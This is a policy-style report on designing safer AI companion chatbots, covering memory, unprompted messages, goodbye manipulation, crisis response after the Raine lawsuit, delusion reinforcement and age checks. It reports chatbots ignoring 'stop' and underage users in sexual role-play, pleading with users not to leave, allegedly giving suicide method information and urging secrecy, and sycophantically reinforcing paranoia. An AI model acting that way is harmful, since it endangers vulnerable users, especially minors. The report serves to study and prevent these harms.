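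Leaving limits on sexual content to each character works badly because chatbots drift from their assigned roles. One user set up a character as a parent, and the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Others reported that the chatbot continued after they told it to stop or said they were underage. Some edited the chatbot's messages to restore the role they had chosen. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi worry that young people will learn from such exchanges that a refusal is negotiable.

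The safest workable design for the example app would turn romance off by default and let adults turn it on. For minors, it would stay off in every persona. The provider's software would store the role the user chose and check each draft reply against it, so that a character created as a mother stays a mother. The word "stop" would end the scene regardless of the persona's instructions. Several people in the Reddit collection asked for this kind of targeted limit, which would block sexual material but still let teenagers use the app for comfort and storytelling.

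### Memory the user can inspect, correct and delete

An app that forgets everything overnight protects privacy well, but the girl would have to explain her quarrel again every evening, and the app would miss warning signs that build up over a week. If the app remembers, the provider must decide what counts as a memory. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines this in the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants built from similar parts. The researchers read the code without running it, and commercial companies rarely publish theirs, so the findings show what developers can build rather than what Replika or Character.AI does.

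The assistant GAIA treats only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, while the companion Miru also stores impressions the model has formed. In the girl's case, "fell out with her best friend in March" is something she said, whereas "has nobody except Sam" would be the model's guess. Once the guess is in memory, the model may treat it as a fact in later replies, and she may come to believe it too.

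Deletion can also mean less than users expect. The assistant Leon marks a record as deleted but removes it permanently only after a retention period, while GAIA keeps outdated facts alongside the current ones. Ombre Brain, a memory component, lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. This resembles human forgetting, but it may preserve a user's most distressing moments the longest.

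The example app could have a page that lists everything Sam remembers and labels each item as stated by the user or inferred by the model. Inferences would expire after a month unless the user confirmed them, and deleting an entry would erase it from storage. But a girl who deletes last week's notes may also remove the context that makes tonight's message look serious. The provider could keep a separate, short-lived safety label if it tells her. CARE adds that a chatbot should not use memory to make itself seem irreplaceable, which would rule out lines such as "nobody knows you like I do".

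### Messages the chatbot starts

Reminders that users have asked for are easier to defend than messages with no purpose except contact, which Feng and colleagues found mainly in companions. GAIA writes first only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks, whereas Miru may send a greeting because the user has gone quiet or has not replied. Users can easily dismiss an unhelpful reminder, but dismissing a "thinking of you" message may feel like rejecting someone.

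A limit on such messages may not hold if the developer only writes it into the prompt instead of enforcing it in code. N.E.K.O, another companion, uses code to stop contacting users after they say goodbye. GAIA's prompt instructs the model to end a mistaken background run without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. In dylan-heartbeat, a companion add-on, a timer activates the model after a period of silence, and the software sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model produces an exact phrase meaning "no action".

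Suppose the example app runs the model once a night for each of its 1,000,000 users and instructs it not to send a message. If the model follows that instruction 99% of the time, the app would still send 10,000 unwanted messages a night, 1,000 of them to minors. A few lines of code that block all messages between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. would prevent this.

The provider also has to decide what happens when a user refuses. Declining a game in N.E.K.O only delays the next invitation. In Leon, a model judges whether the user has refused, so it could misread "maybe later". Miru writes the user's reactions to earlier messages into its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows this record to the user. When the girl turns Sam's messages off, they should stay off until she turns them back on.

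Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, most of whom regarded them as romantic partners. One had programmed hers to wake on a schedule. After one wake-up, it searched the website of a school she had once mentioned regretting not attending. She was deeply moved, and said that although she had programmed it to wake, it had decided for itself what to do next. If people who set the timer themselves can feel this way, a 15-year-old who doesn't know about the timer probably will too. This is a strong reason to keep such messages away from minors.

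### Session limits and breaks

Locking the app after a fixed time is simple, and it helps people who can't stop on their own. But a lock may interrupt a distressing conversation, and Namvarpour and colleagues argue that abrupt limits undermine users' control and can cause shock rather than relief. They cite video game research in which players felt less frustrated if they could save their progress before stopping.

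A gentler design would give conversations an ending. At twenty to midnight, Sam could pause the story, save it and suggest picking it up another day. Users could also set their own limits, such as no chats after eleven on school nights. Many teenagers in the Character.AI posts wanted to cut down and asked other people how. Some found that the urge faded once they were seeing friends again or had started a relationship, so suggesting that users meet someone may help more than showing them a countdown.

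As with AI notices, there seems to be no published trial of how break reminders affect companion users. The experiment in which Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for two weeks suggests that using AI less can slightly reduce loneliness, but a block is a much stronger measure than a pop-up. The provider can at least test whether its reminder has any effect by randomly withholding it in some sessions and comparing the share of people who stop within five minutes with and without it.

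### When the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. Simulated users exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. The replies were manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, produced no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the average to about 31%.

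The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed that it would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few replies ignored the goodbye.

The researchers tested whether these replies work by asking 1,161 American adults to talk to a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then end the conversation or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

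| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

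The hint of one more thing to say increased the number of messages more than fourteenfold, the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 14x". Time spent rose about sixfold. People stayed because they were curious, not because they enjoyed the conversation more. In a third experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they wanted to leave, and many were polite.

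The participants were paid adults talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, and a minute or so of extra chat is not emotional dependence. The table still gives reason to doubt that the market will correct the problem. Clinging and coercive replies put people off, but the most effective tactic did not increase users' intention to leave the imaginary company. De Freitas (2026), in a summary for a talk of the same title, adds that people who recognise the manipulative intent become less curious. Children may find that intent difficult to recognise.

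In a preliminary study by the same team, nearly a quarter of companion users said goodbye before leaving. If 250,000 of the example app's users say goodbye once a week, a manipulation rate of 37.4% would affect 93,500 of them each week, including 9,350 minors if minors say goodbye as often as adults. Preventing this takes little effort. When the girl writes that she is going to bed, Sam can wish her good night. A classifier can block any draft reply that contains a plea, a new question or a hint at a secret. As a kinder model for a final parting, Knox and colleagues suggest some Tamagotchis, 1990s digital pets that grew up, found a partner and left without dying.

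### Adult choice and the value of these relationships

Many users would object, with good reason, to making companion chatbots as unlike companions as possible. People in the Reddit collection described getting immediate help when their parents were unavailable and a professional appointment was weeks away. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and found this less awkward than with a person. Others used fictional scenes to describe panic or painful memories that they could not talk about directly. Adults who value such conversations and know what the chatbot is have a strong claim to decide for themselves whether the conversations are good for them.

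The evidence of harm isn't strong enough to defeat that claim for adults in general. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested a real companion app, Replika, for 21 days and found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But an experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, described by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, found that four weeks of chatbot conversations could leave people lonelier. The risk also seems uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. These people also have the most to lose if a provider takes the companion away.

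The best objection to leaving everything to user choice is that what people want in the moment can conflict with what they want on reflection. Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving them the cigarette satisfies only the first wish. Similarly, a companion that always supplies one more chapter satisfies the user's wish to keep going at midnight, but not their wish to be awake at work the next day.

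Respect for choice therefore supports letting adults choose a romantic persona, a long memory or a daily greeting, provided that they can easily reverse the choice. But a chatbot that manipulates users into staying after they say goodbye disregards their choice to leave. Even an adult who enjoys a jealous character in a story should have a way to leave that the character can't interfere with, such as a button that ends the session at once.

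### What the product team is rewarded for

None of these rules will last long if the people who maintain the product earn their bonuses by breaking them. Suppose a product manager at the example app tests the "one more thing" reply. At 82 extra seconds per goodbye, 250,000 goodbyes a week would add about 5,700 hours of use. Measured by hours of use, the test would look successful, even though users enjoyed the reply no more than a plain goodbye. OpenAI's sycophantic update also looked good before release because the users who tried it liked it.

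Time spent and return visits are useful measures because they are easy to track and an app can only help people who use it. But Knox and colleagues observe that some developers have gone further and made engagement the explicit goal, as with the companion XiaoIce. A chatbot trained towards that goal could learn to plead with users not to leave, even if no developer scripted it to do so.

The example app could measure how often users who say goodbye leave within a minute, how often minors chat after midnight, and how users answer a monthly question about time with friends. Its developer would reject any change that increased use but made these figures worse, and the person accountable for safety could stop a release without the product manager's agreement. Tests of these changes should run for months, since two weeks would be too short to show slow effects on friendships.

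Subscription income must be interpreted with similar care. One person in the Reddit collection kept renewing a paid plan because losing access to the companion felt unbearable. In the company's accounts, those renewals look the same as a satisfied customer's.

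## Responding to suicidal talk, self-harm and delusions

A plain good night is usually the right reply when the girl says she is going to bed, but not if she has also told Sam that evening that nobody would notice if she stopped coming to school. For conversations like that, the provider needs a crisis pathway, a planned sequence of steps that its software and staff follow when a user may be in danger. The steps are to detect the risk, change the chatbot's reply, offer help the user can reach, involve another person where justified, follow up, and record what happened. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death concerns nearly all of these steps.

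### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. They say ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a farewell note.

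Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI's software had detected. The company's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, allegedly flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. ChatGPT's memory held his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". His parents say OpenAI never stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

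His parents also blame changes to OpenAI's written rules for its models. ChatGPT had originally refused to discuss self-harm, but they allege that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give users a space to feel heard and never to change the subject or quit the conversation. They say that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

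OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that Adam had described years of suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and had said that people ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI's argument that Adam had violated its terms of use. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

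Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies, so the referrals don't refute the family's main allegation. But even with that many flags, a different response might not have saved him.

The case is now part of a much larger proceeding. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT cases that the plaintiffs wanted California's courts to handle together. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December, he was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from product liability law,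 while the families argue that its design choices are product defects. The court does not appear to have ruled on that question or set a trial date.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content that they should have.

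*Technological folie à deux* suggests a plausible mechanism. A model adapts to the patterns in the conversation so far, so after three hundred intimate, hopeless messages, another is a likely continuation. Models also behave most predictably in conversations that resemble their training material, and a conversation that lasts for days may resemble very little of it.

The Raines' complaint cites test results consistent with this. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on OpenAI's single-prompt test for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in multi-turn tests, which run a whole conversation. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

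OpenAI later announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. It released a retrained default model in October 2025. The Decoder reports that the share of acceptable replies about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI put the model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%. By February 2026, the company was simulating extended conversations about mental health, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

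OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the safe response rate could, for example, have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

These results come from OpenAI's own tests of cases it selected as difficult, so they are better evidence of improvement than of how often ChatGPT now fails. But outside tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute after August 2026 still found no crisis referral in more than a quarter of the cases that needed one. One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after the October retraining. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency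 services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, and that it later agreed to schedule social media posts to appear after his death. The court has not tested these allegations.

If the provider of the example app rents its model, it can still repeat the safety instructions next to the newest message, where the model is less likely to overlook them after a long conversation. It can also withhold the previous three hundred messages from the classifier that checks draft replies, so that the mood of the conversation can't influence the check. That classifier would miss replies that are dangerous only in context, so a second check should cover the whole conversation.

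### Detecting risk across the whole conversation

The figures in the Raine complaint show how much the number of messages that trigger a response depends on the provider's threshold. Responding only to scores above 90% would have caught 23 messages, while a 50% threshold would have caught 181. The rise in weekly flags was a clearer warning than most single scores could be. The last photograph Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, although months of conversation made its meaning obvious.

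A detector should therefore consider the latest message together with changes over days and weeks. In the girl's case, these changes might include worse sleep, a lost friendship and a new habit of talking about herself in the past tense, none of which would justify an alarm on its own.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to connect separate chats. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes.

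If the girl writes a story about a suicidal character and the software mistakenly notes the feelings as hers, Sam may treat her as fragile for weeks. The provider could reduce that risk by storing the reason for each note and letting her correct the note, as she can with Sam's other memories. It should also keep the notes out of the data it uses for personalisation or advertising.

### The false-alarm calculation

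A detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Suppose the example app's detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity over a week. At ChatGPT's reported rate, 1,500 of the app's 1,000,000 weekly users would show signs of suicidal planning.

| | Signs of suicidal planning | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
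| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 1,350 of the 1,500 people and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. About 12% of its flags are therefore correct (1,350 of 11,335). False alarms outnumber correct flags because the group without signs of planning is more than 600 times as large as the group with them.

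A flag still raises the chance that a user is showing signs of suicidal planning about eightyfold, from 0.15% to about 12%. That is enough to justify a careful question from Sam, but not a call to the police.

| Response to every flag | Effect on the 1,350 users at risk | Effect on the 9,985 wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply and a direct question | A chance to say more | A question that may seem odd |
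| Card with a helpline | A route to trained help | A card to dismiss |
| Review by staff | A person may see what the software missed | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Message to a trusted contact | Someone may check on them | A friend or relative worries without cause |
| Call to emergency services | Possible rescue, or a frightening visit | A needless and possibly dangerous visit |

Automatic referral to the emergency services would be hard to defend, even for a well-intentioned company with a better detector than most. If the example app referred every flag, it would make more than half a million mistaken referrals a year. It would also have to collect the addresses of people who had never expected to need emergency help.

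The provider could make the detector stricter. With a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 70%, about half of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 450 people instead of 150. The provider would do best to set two thresholds. The lower one would trigger a gentler reply, which does little harm when the flag is wrong, and the higher one would send the conversation to a trained person.

These results also depend on how common suicidal planning is among the app's users. If the rate were three times ChatGPT's, 29% of the original detector's flags would be correct. A provider should also check whether a supplier's figures are per message or per person. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

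Overall accuracy is an even less useful figure. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's documentation gives an accuracy of up to 99.8% for detecting self-harm content. In the example app, 998,500 of the 1,000,000 users show no signs of suicidal planning, so a detector that never flagged anybody would be 99.85% accurate while missing all 1,500 users who do show signs.

### Changing the reply

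The simplest change is for the chatbot to refuse to continue. A refusal can't supply dangerous information, and the Raines argue that OpenAI gave up a clear protection when it abandoned its old rule. But a user who has finally told someone about their suicidal thoughts may take "I can't answer that" as proof that nobody wants to hear about them. Namvarpour and colleagues' warning about impersonal brush-offs applies especially here. People may also learn which words end a conversation and stop using them, which would make them harder to help.

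OpenAI's later instructions required ChatGPT to keep talking about self-harm without encouraging it. The Raines call these instructions contradictory, but a good counsellor does both. It is difficult for a chatbot to do both through hundreds of messages, and GPT-4o's test results suggest that it often couldn't.

A better rule is to refuse the dangerous request but keep responding to the person. OpenAI's "safe completions" method trains a model to help as far as it safely can, which may mean giving a partial answer. For a user in crisis, the chatbot would withhold information about methods of suicide or self-harm, acknowledge what the user feels, and steer them towards someone who can help. It shouldn't agree that the user's situation is hopeless, even to sound sympathetic.

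When a user's meaning is unclear, the chatbot should ask. The Raines allege that OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to assume good intentions and forbade it to ask users to clarify what they meant. Sam could say, "When you say nobody would notice, are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" If the girl says she only meant that school is boring, the only harm from the false alarm is one awkward question.

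The provider of a companion app must also decide what happens to the persona. If an anonymous safety notice suddenly replaces Sam, the girl may feel that her friend has left at the worst moment. If Sam stays fully in character, she may not realise that the question is serious. The provider could keep the name and familiar tone but end any role-play, shorten the replies and stop Sam from inviting her to talk all night. These changes should last for the rest of the conversation, because one cheerful message doesn't mean the danger has passed.

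The detector will miss 150 people a week, so the chatbot's ordinary replies have to be safe as well. A chatbot that gives out dangerous information unless the detector intervenes will give it to some of those 150 people.

### Help that fits the user's country

In August 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT referred people in the United States to 988, the national crisis line, people in Britain to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an international directory of helplines. A directory is better than a foreign number that doesn't connect, but someone in distress has to search it for a helpline.

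The example app could choose a helpline based on the user's approximate location and let them change the country with one tap. Language is a poor guide to country, since an English-speaking user might be in Ireland, Kenya or Australia. The app doesn't need precise location to display a national phone number, although it would make the choice more reliable.

OpenAI said at the time that it had built its choice of helpline into the model's behaviour. A model can give a wrong number or leave it out, so it is safer for ordinary software to display a helpline card drawn from a list that staff check regularly. The card should include a text or online chat service where one exists, because a girl whose parents are in the next room may not want to speak aloud.

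Even a correct helpline number may not be enough. In OpenAI's own account of the Raine case, ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, and Adam said that people had ignored his requests for help. If a user says that a suggestion has failed, the chatbot should ask what happened and offer another route, such as a school counsellor, a doctor or a different relative, even if repeating the same number might satisfy a checklist.

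### Bringing in another person

Human reviewers can understand jokes, fiction and family circumstances that a classifier gets wrong, but they need time. If each review took ten minutes, the 11,335 weekly flags would take about 1,890 hours, or 54 people reviewing for 35 hours a week. The stricter detector would produce about 2,050 flags and require ten people, before allowing for nights, holidays and breaks. The provider would also have to look after the reviewers, because they would be reading about suicide all day.

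Users lose some privacy each time staff review a chat. Even those who knew this could happen may feel betrayed. Some will confide less, including people who would have accepted help. The provider can limit the damage by explaining before a crisis when staff can read chats, showing reviewers only the relevant part of the conversation, and recording who opened it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, introduced that May, that lets adult users nominate one adult whom the company may alert. The nominee must accept the invitation within a week. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message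 saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. The message contains no quotations or transcripts.

Several of these choices reduce the harm of a mistake. The user has consented, can choose a friend instead of a parent, and gets a warning first. Human review matters most. If 5% of the example app's adults had named a contact and the app sent a message for every flag, it would contact about 61 people a week for good reason and 449 because of a false alarm. (This assumes that adults who name a contact have the same level of risk as everyone else.)

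The most isolated users may have nobody to nominate, and those most afraid of being discovered may never turn the feature on. An hour is fast for human review but slow in an emergency. According to the Raines' complaint, Adam's last exchange with ChatGPT was at about 4:30 a.m., when a parent could easily sleep through a text message.

Trusted Contact is for adults. For teenagers, OpenAI can alert a parent whose account is linked to theirs. Parents have a stronger claim to know than friends do, and are often best placed to act. But a child may be afraid of a parent. Before the example app contacted the girl's parents, a reviewer would need to check whether she had described violence or threats at home. If she had, the app would need another option, such as a child protection service.

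OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might report imminent threats of serious harm to others to law enforcement after human review, but that it was not referring self-harm cases because ChatGPT conversations are so private. Not referring self-harm cases is a reasonable default given the false-alarm figures, but it is harder to justify when a reviewer has seen a stated plan, a time and a location, and no trusted person has answered. The example app could allow referral only in those cases, with a named senior employee making the decision.

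### Following up and recording the event

A crisis can continue after the user closes the app. The next time the girl opens it, Sam could say that last night sounded hard and ask how she is now and whether she managed to reach anyone. This should happen inside the app, because a lock-screen message could reveal the subject to a classmate and would conflict with the earlier decision to stop Sam from sending messages to minors.

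The provider also needs a rule for when to stop following up. If Sam raised the subject every day, the girl could feel defined by one bad night. A cautious start would be one question at her next visit and another about a week later, with more only if she wants it or new signs of danger appear. If she doesn't come back, the provider can't tell whether she got help, lost interest or came to harm.

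The record of a flagged conversation should include the time, the reason for the flag, the detector's score, the model version, the help displayed and any decision by a reviewer. It should include only as much of the conversation as someone would need to understand those decisions. Few people should have access, and most records should have a deletion date.

Companies need detectors to find users in danger and learn why safeguards failed, but the flags can also be used against them in court, which gives them a commercial reason to keep poor records. The flags in Adam Raine's conversations, for example, are now central to his parents' case, and they would not exist if the company had never run a detector.

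### How a chatbot and a user reinforce a false belief

Delusions need a different response, because the conversation itself may be strengthening them. *Technological folie à deux* takes its name from a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce the same delusion. The paper uses "belief" loosely for the chatbot, without claiming that chatbots have beliefs as people do.

The process can start with an ordinary worry. In the paper's example, a user whose colleagues went to lunch without inviting them asks whether the exclusion was deliberate. A sycophantic chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. Its reply is fluent and confident, and the user takes it as an independent opinion, although it largely reflects how they framed the question.

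The user then returns with a stronger claim, that the team is trying to push them out. The chatbot generates its next reply partly from that message, which makes further agreement more likely. The user may also grow attached to the chatbot and spend less time with people who could suggest a more ordinary explanation, such as that somebody forgot to send the invitation.

Some people are more vulnerable to this loop. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so a single supportive reply may influence them more. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and so miss chances to learn that people are friendlier than they feared.

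The researchers tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations, each ten turns long. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia. Another played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted more in the user's next one (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's slightly more strongly (0.45).

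This shows that the loop can occur between two copies of a language model. It is weak evidence of how often it happens to people, because a simulated user may be much easier to persuade than a real one. The researchers also instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia, assuming that a long conversation might produce similar behaviour. They acknowledge that many parts of their proposal are speculative.

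The clinical evidence is suggestive. Two of the paper's researchers had seen similar dynamics among patients with emerging psychosis or mania in British clinics, but such cases can't establish that a chatbot caused the illness. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, so heavy chatbot use may be a result of the illness.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion. After the company worked with mental health experts on the October 2025 update, the share of desired replies in conversations suggesting psychosis or mania rose from 27% to 92%, according to heise's *ChatGPT*. The improvement shows that the chatbot's behaviour can change a great deal, but not whether fewer users became ill. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients over time and compare their symptoms with their chat histories. Clinicians could begin by asking,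 as *Technological folie à deux* recommends, whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned.

A provider doesn't need to wait for that research before stopping its chatbot from endorsing false beliefs. OpenAI gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with curiosity could reinforce the belief. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before the user does anything. In the case of the uninvited colleague, Sam could acknowledge that being left out hurts without confirming the explanation, then mention that it may have been an oversight and suggest asking someone on the team.

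Delusions are harder to detect than suicidal talk because each message may sound only slightly stranger than the last. Filters for openly dangerous statements will miss this change. The provider could compare how certain a user sounds about a belief from one week to the next. In May 2026, OpenAI's safety summaries covered only self-harm and harm to others, not delusions.

False alarms would also be more common. At ChatGPT's reported rate, 700 of the example app's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. A detector with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 630 of them and wrongly flag 9,993 others, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct. Alerting someone else could be harmful even when the flag is right, because it would confirm the belief of a person who already thinks others are watching them.

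## Establishing age and protecting minors

The provider of the example app has decided that Sam won't flirt with minors or send them messages at night. Neither rule protects the 15-year-old girl if the app treats her as an adult, and she can enter any date of birth at sign-up. The provider therefore needs age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a date of birth to inspecting a passport.

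### Five ways to establish age

Self-declaration is the cheapest method. The user enters a date of birth or ticks a box, and the provider accepts the answer, so it works only when users are honest. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* cite a survey in which 8% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app and 2% had used one intended for adults, or roughly a quarter of those who had used any.

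Behavioural age prediction runs in the background, using a model to estimate from patterns of activity whether each account belongs to a minor or an adult. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age as signals. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. It acknowledges that the predictions are "not perfect" but gives no error rate. The system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

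Facial estimation uses a model to estimate the user's age from a live selfie. Errors matter most for people close to 18. If the estimates were right on average but varied around the true age with a standard deviation of three years, about 16% of 15-year-olds and 37% of 17-year-olds would pass as 18. Raising the pass mark to an estimated age of 21 would reduce those figures to 2% and 9%, but three-quarters of 19-year-olds would fail and need another way to prove their age.

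Checking an ID avoids estimating age from a face. Persona, the company that verifies ages for OpenAI, reads the date of birth on a passport, driving licence or other official ID and compares the photo with a selfie. This makes it harder for a child to use a parent's licence, though a convincing forgery or an older sibling's ID might still work. It also excludes adults who have no suitable document.

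Finally, the provider can rely on a signal from the user's device or app store, which may already hold an age that a parent entered or the store checked. The signal is only as reliable as that original entry or check. When eSafety questioned four companion services in 2025, Apple's age check applied only if someone had turned on parental controls. Apple announced stricter checks for adult-rated apps in Australia in February 2026, but an app store check doesn't apply when a user opens the same service in a web browser.

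| Method | Data it needs | Easy ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Date of birth | Enter an earlier year |
| Prediction from behaviour | Activity times, patterns of use, topics | Open a new account |
| Facial estimation | Live image of the face | Have an older person take the selfie |
| Document | Image of an ID, often with a selfie | Borrow or forge an ID |
| Device or app store | Age held by the store or set by a parent | Use the website or an adult's phone |

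A service that applies its rules country by country has a further weakness, because a virtual private network (VPN) can hide the user's location. Chub AI, one of the four services, told Australians who searched for some of its characters that the law restricted certain content in their country and that they should use a VPN.

### What the errors cost the example app

Suppose the example app predicts age from behaviour, and its model misclassifies 10% of minors as adults and 5% of adults as minors. The model would miss 10,000 of the app's 100,000 minors, and 45,000 of its 900,000 adults would have to prove their age. The app would put 135,000 people in the protected mode, a third of them adults.

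The provider can move the threshold at which the model classifies someone as a minor, but reducing one error increases the other. The following figures assume that minors' and adults' scores form two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the 10% and 5% error rates.

| Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors |
|---|---|
| 20,000 (20%) | 16,700 (1.9%) |
| 10,000 (10%) | 45,000 (5%) |
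| 5,000 (5%) | 90,000 (10%) |
| 1,000 (1%) | 247,000 (27%) |

As fewer minors are missed, more adults must be sent to an age check for each additional minor found. Reducing the number of missed minors from 10,000 to 5,000 sends another 45,000 adults to a check, or nine for each additional minor found. Reducing it from 5,000 to 1,000 sends another 157,000 adults, or about 39 for each.

An adult misclassified as a minor can usually fix the mistake with a selfie, but a 13-year-old misclassified as an adult may get sexual role-play. That is a good reason to accept many more errors about adults than about minors. But minors can also use the selfie check to leave the protected mode. If a third of the 90,000 minors the model had identified tried it, and 5% of those passed, 1,500 would return to the adult version. In OpenAI's system such a mistake could last, because the company stops predicting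 a user's age once the user has verified it.

The provider can avoid part of this trade-off by checking age when a user asks for a risky feature. Romance in the example app is off until an adult turns it on, so the app could ask for proof of age then. If one adult in ten wanted romance, 90,000 people would verify their age, but only to use a feature they had chosen. A minor whom the prediction model had missed would still face the check before any romantic scene. The provider would still need to predict age for protections that should apply from the first message, such as stopping notifications in Sam's voice.

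### OpenAI's age prediction in practice

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026 and says it defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT when unsure of a user's age. If the reported 12% error rate applied to all of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, about 12 million of them would have access to the adult version. The consequences would have been worse if OpenAI had launched its planned erotic "adult mode", which it postponed indefinitely in March, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems.

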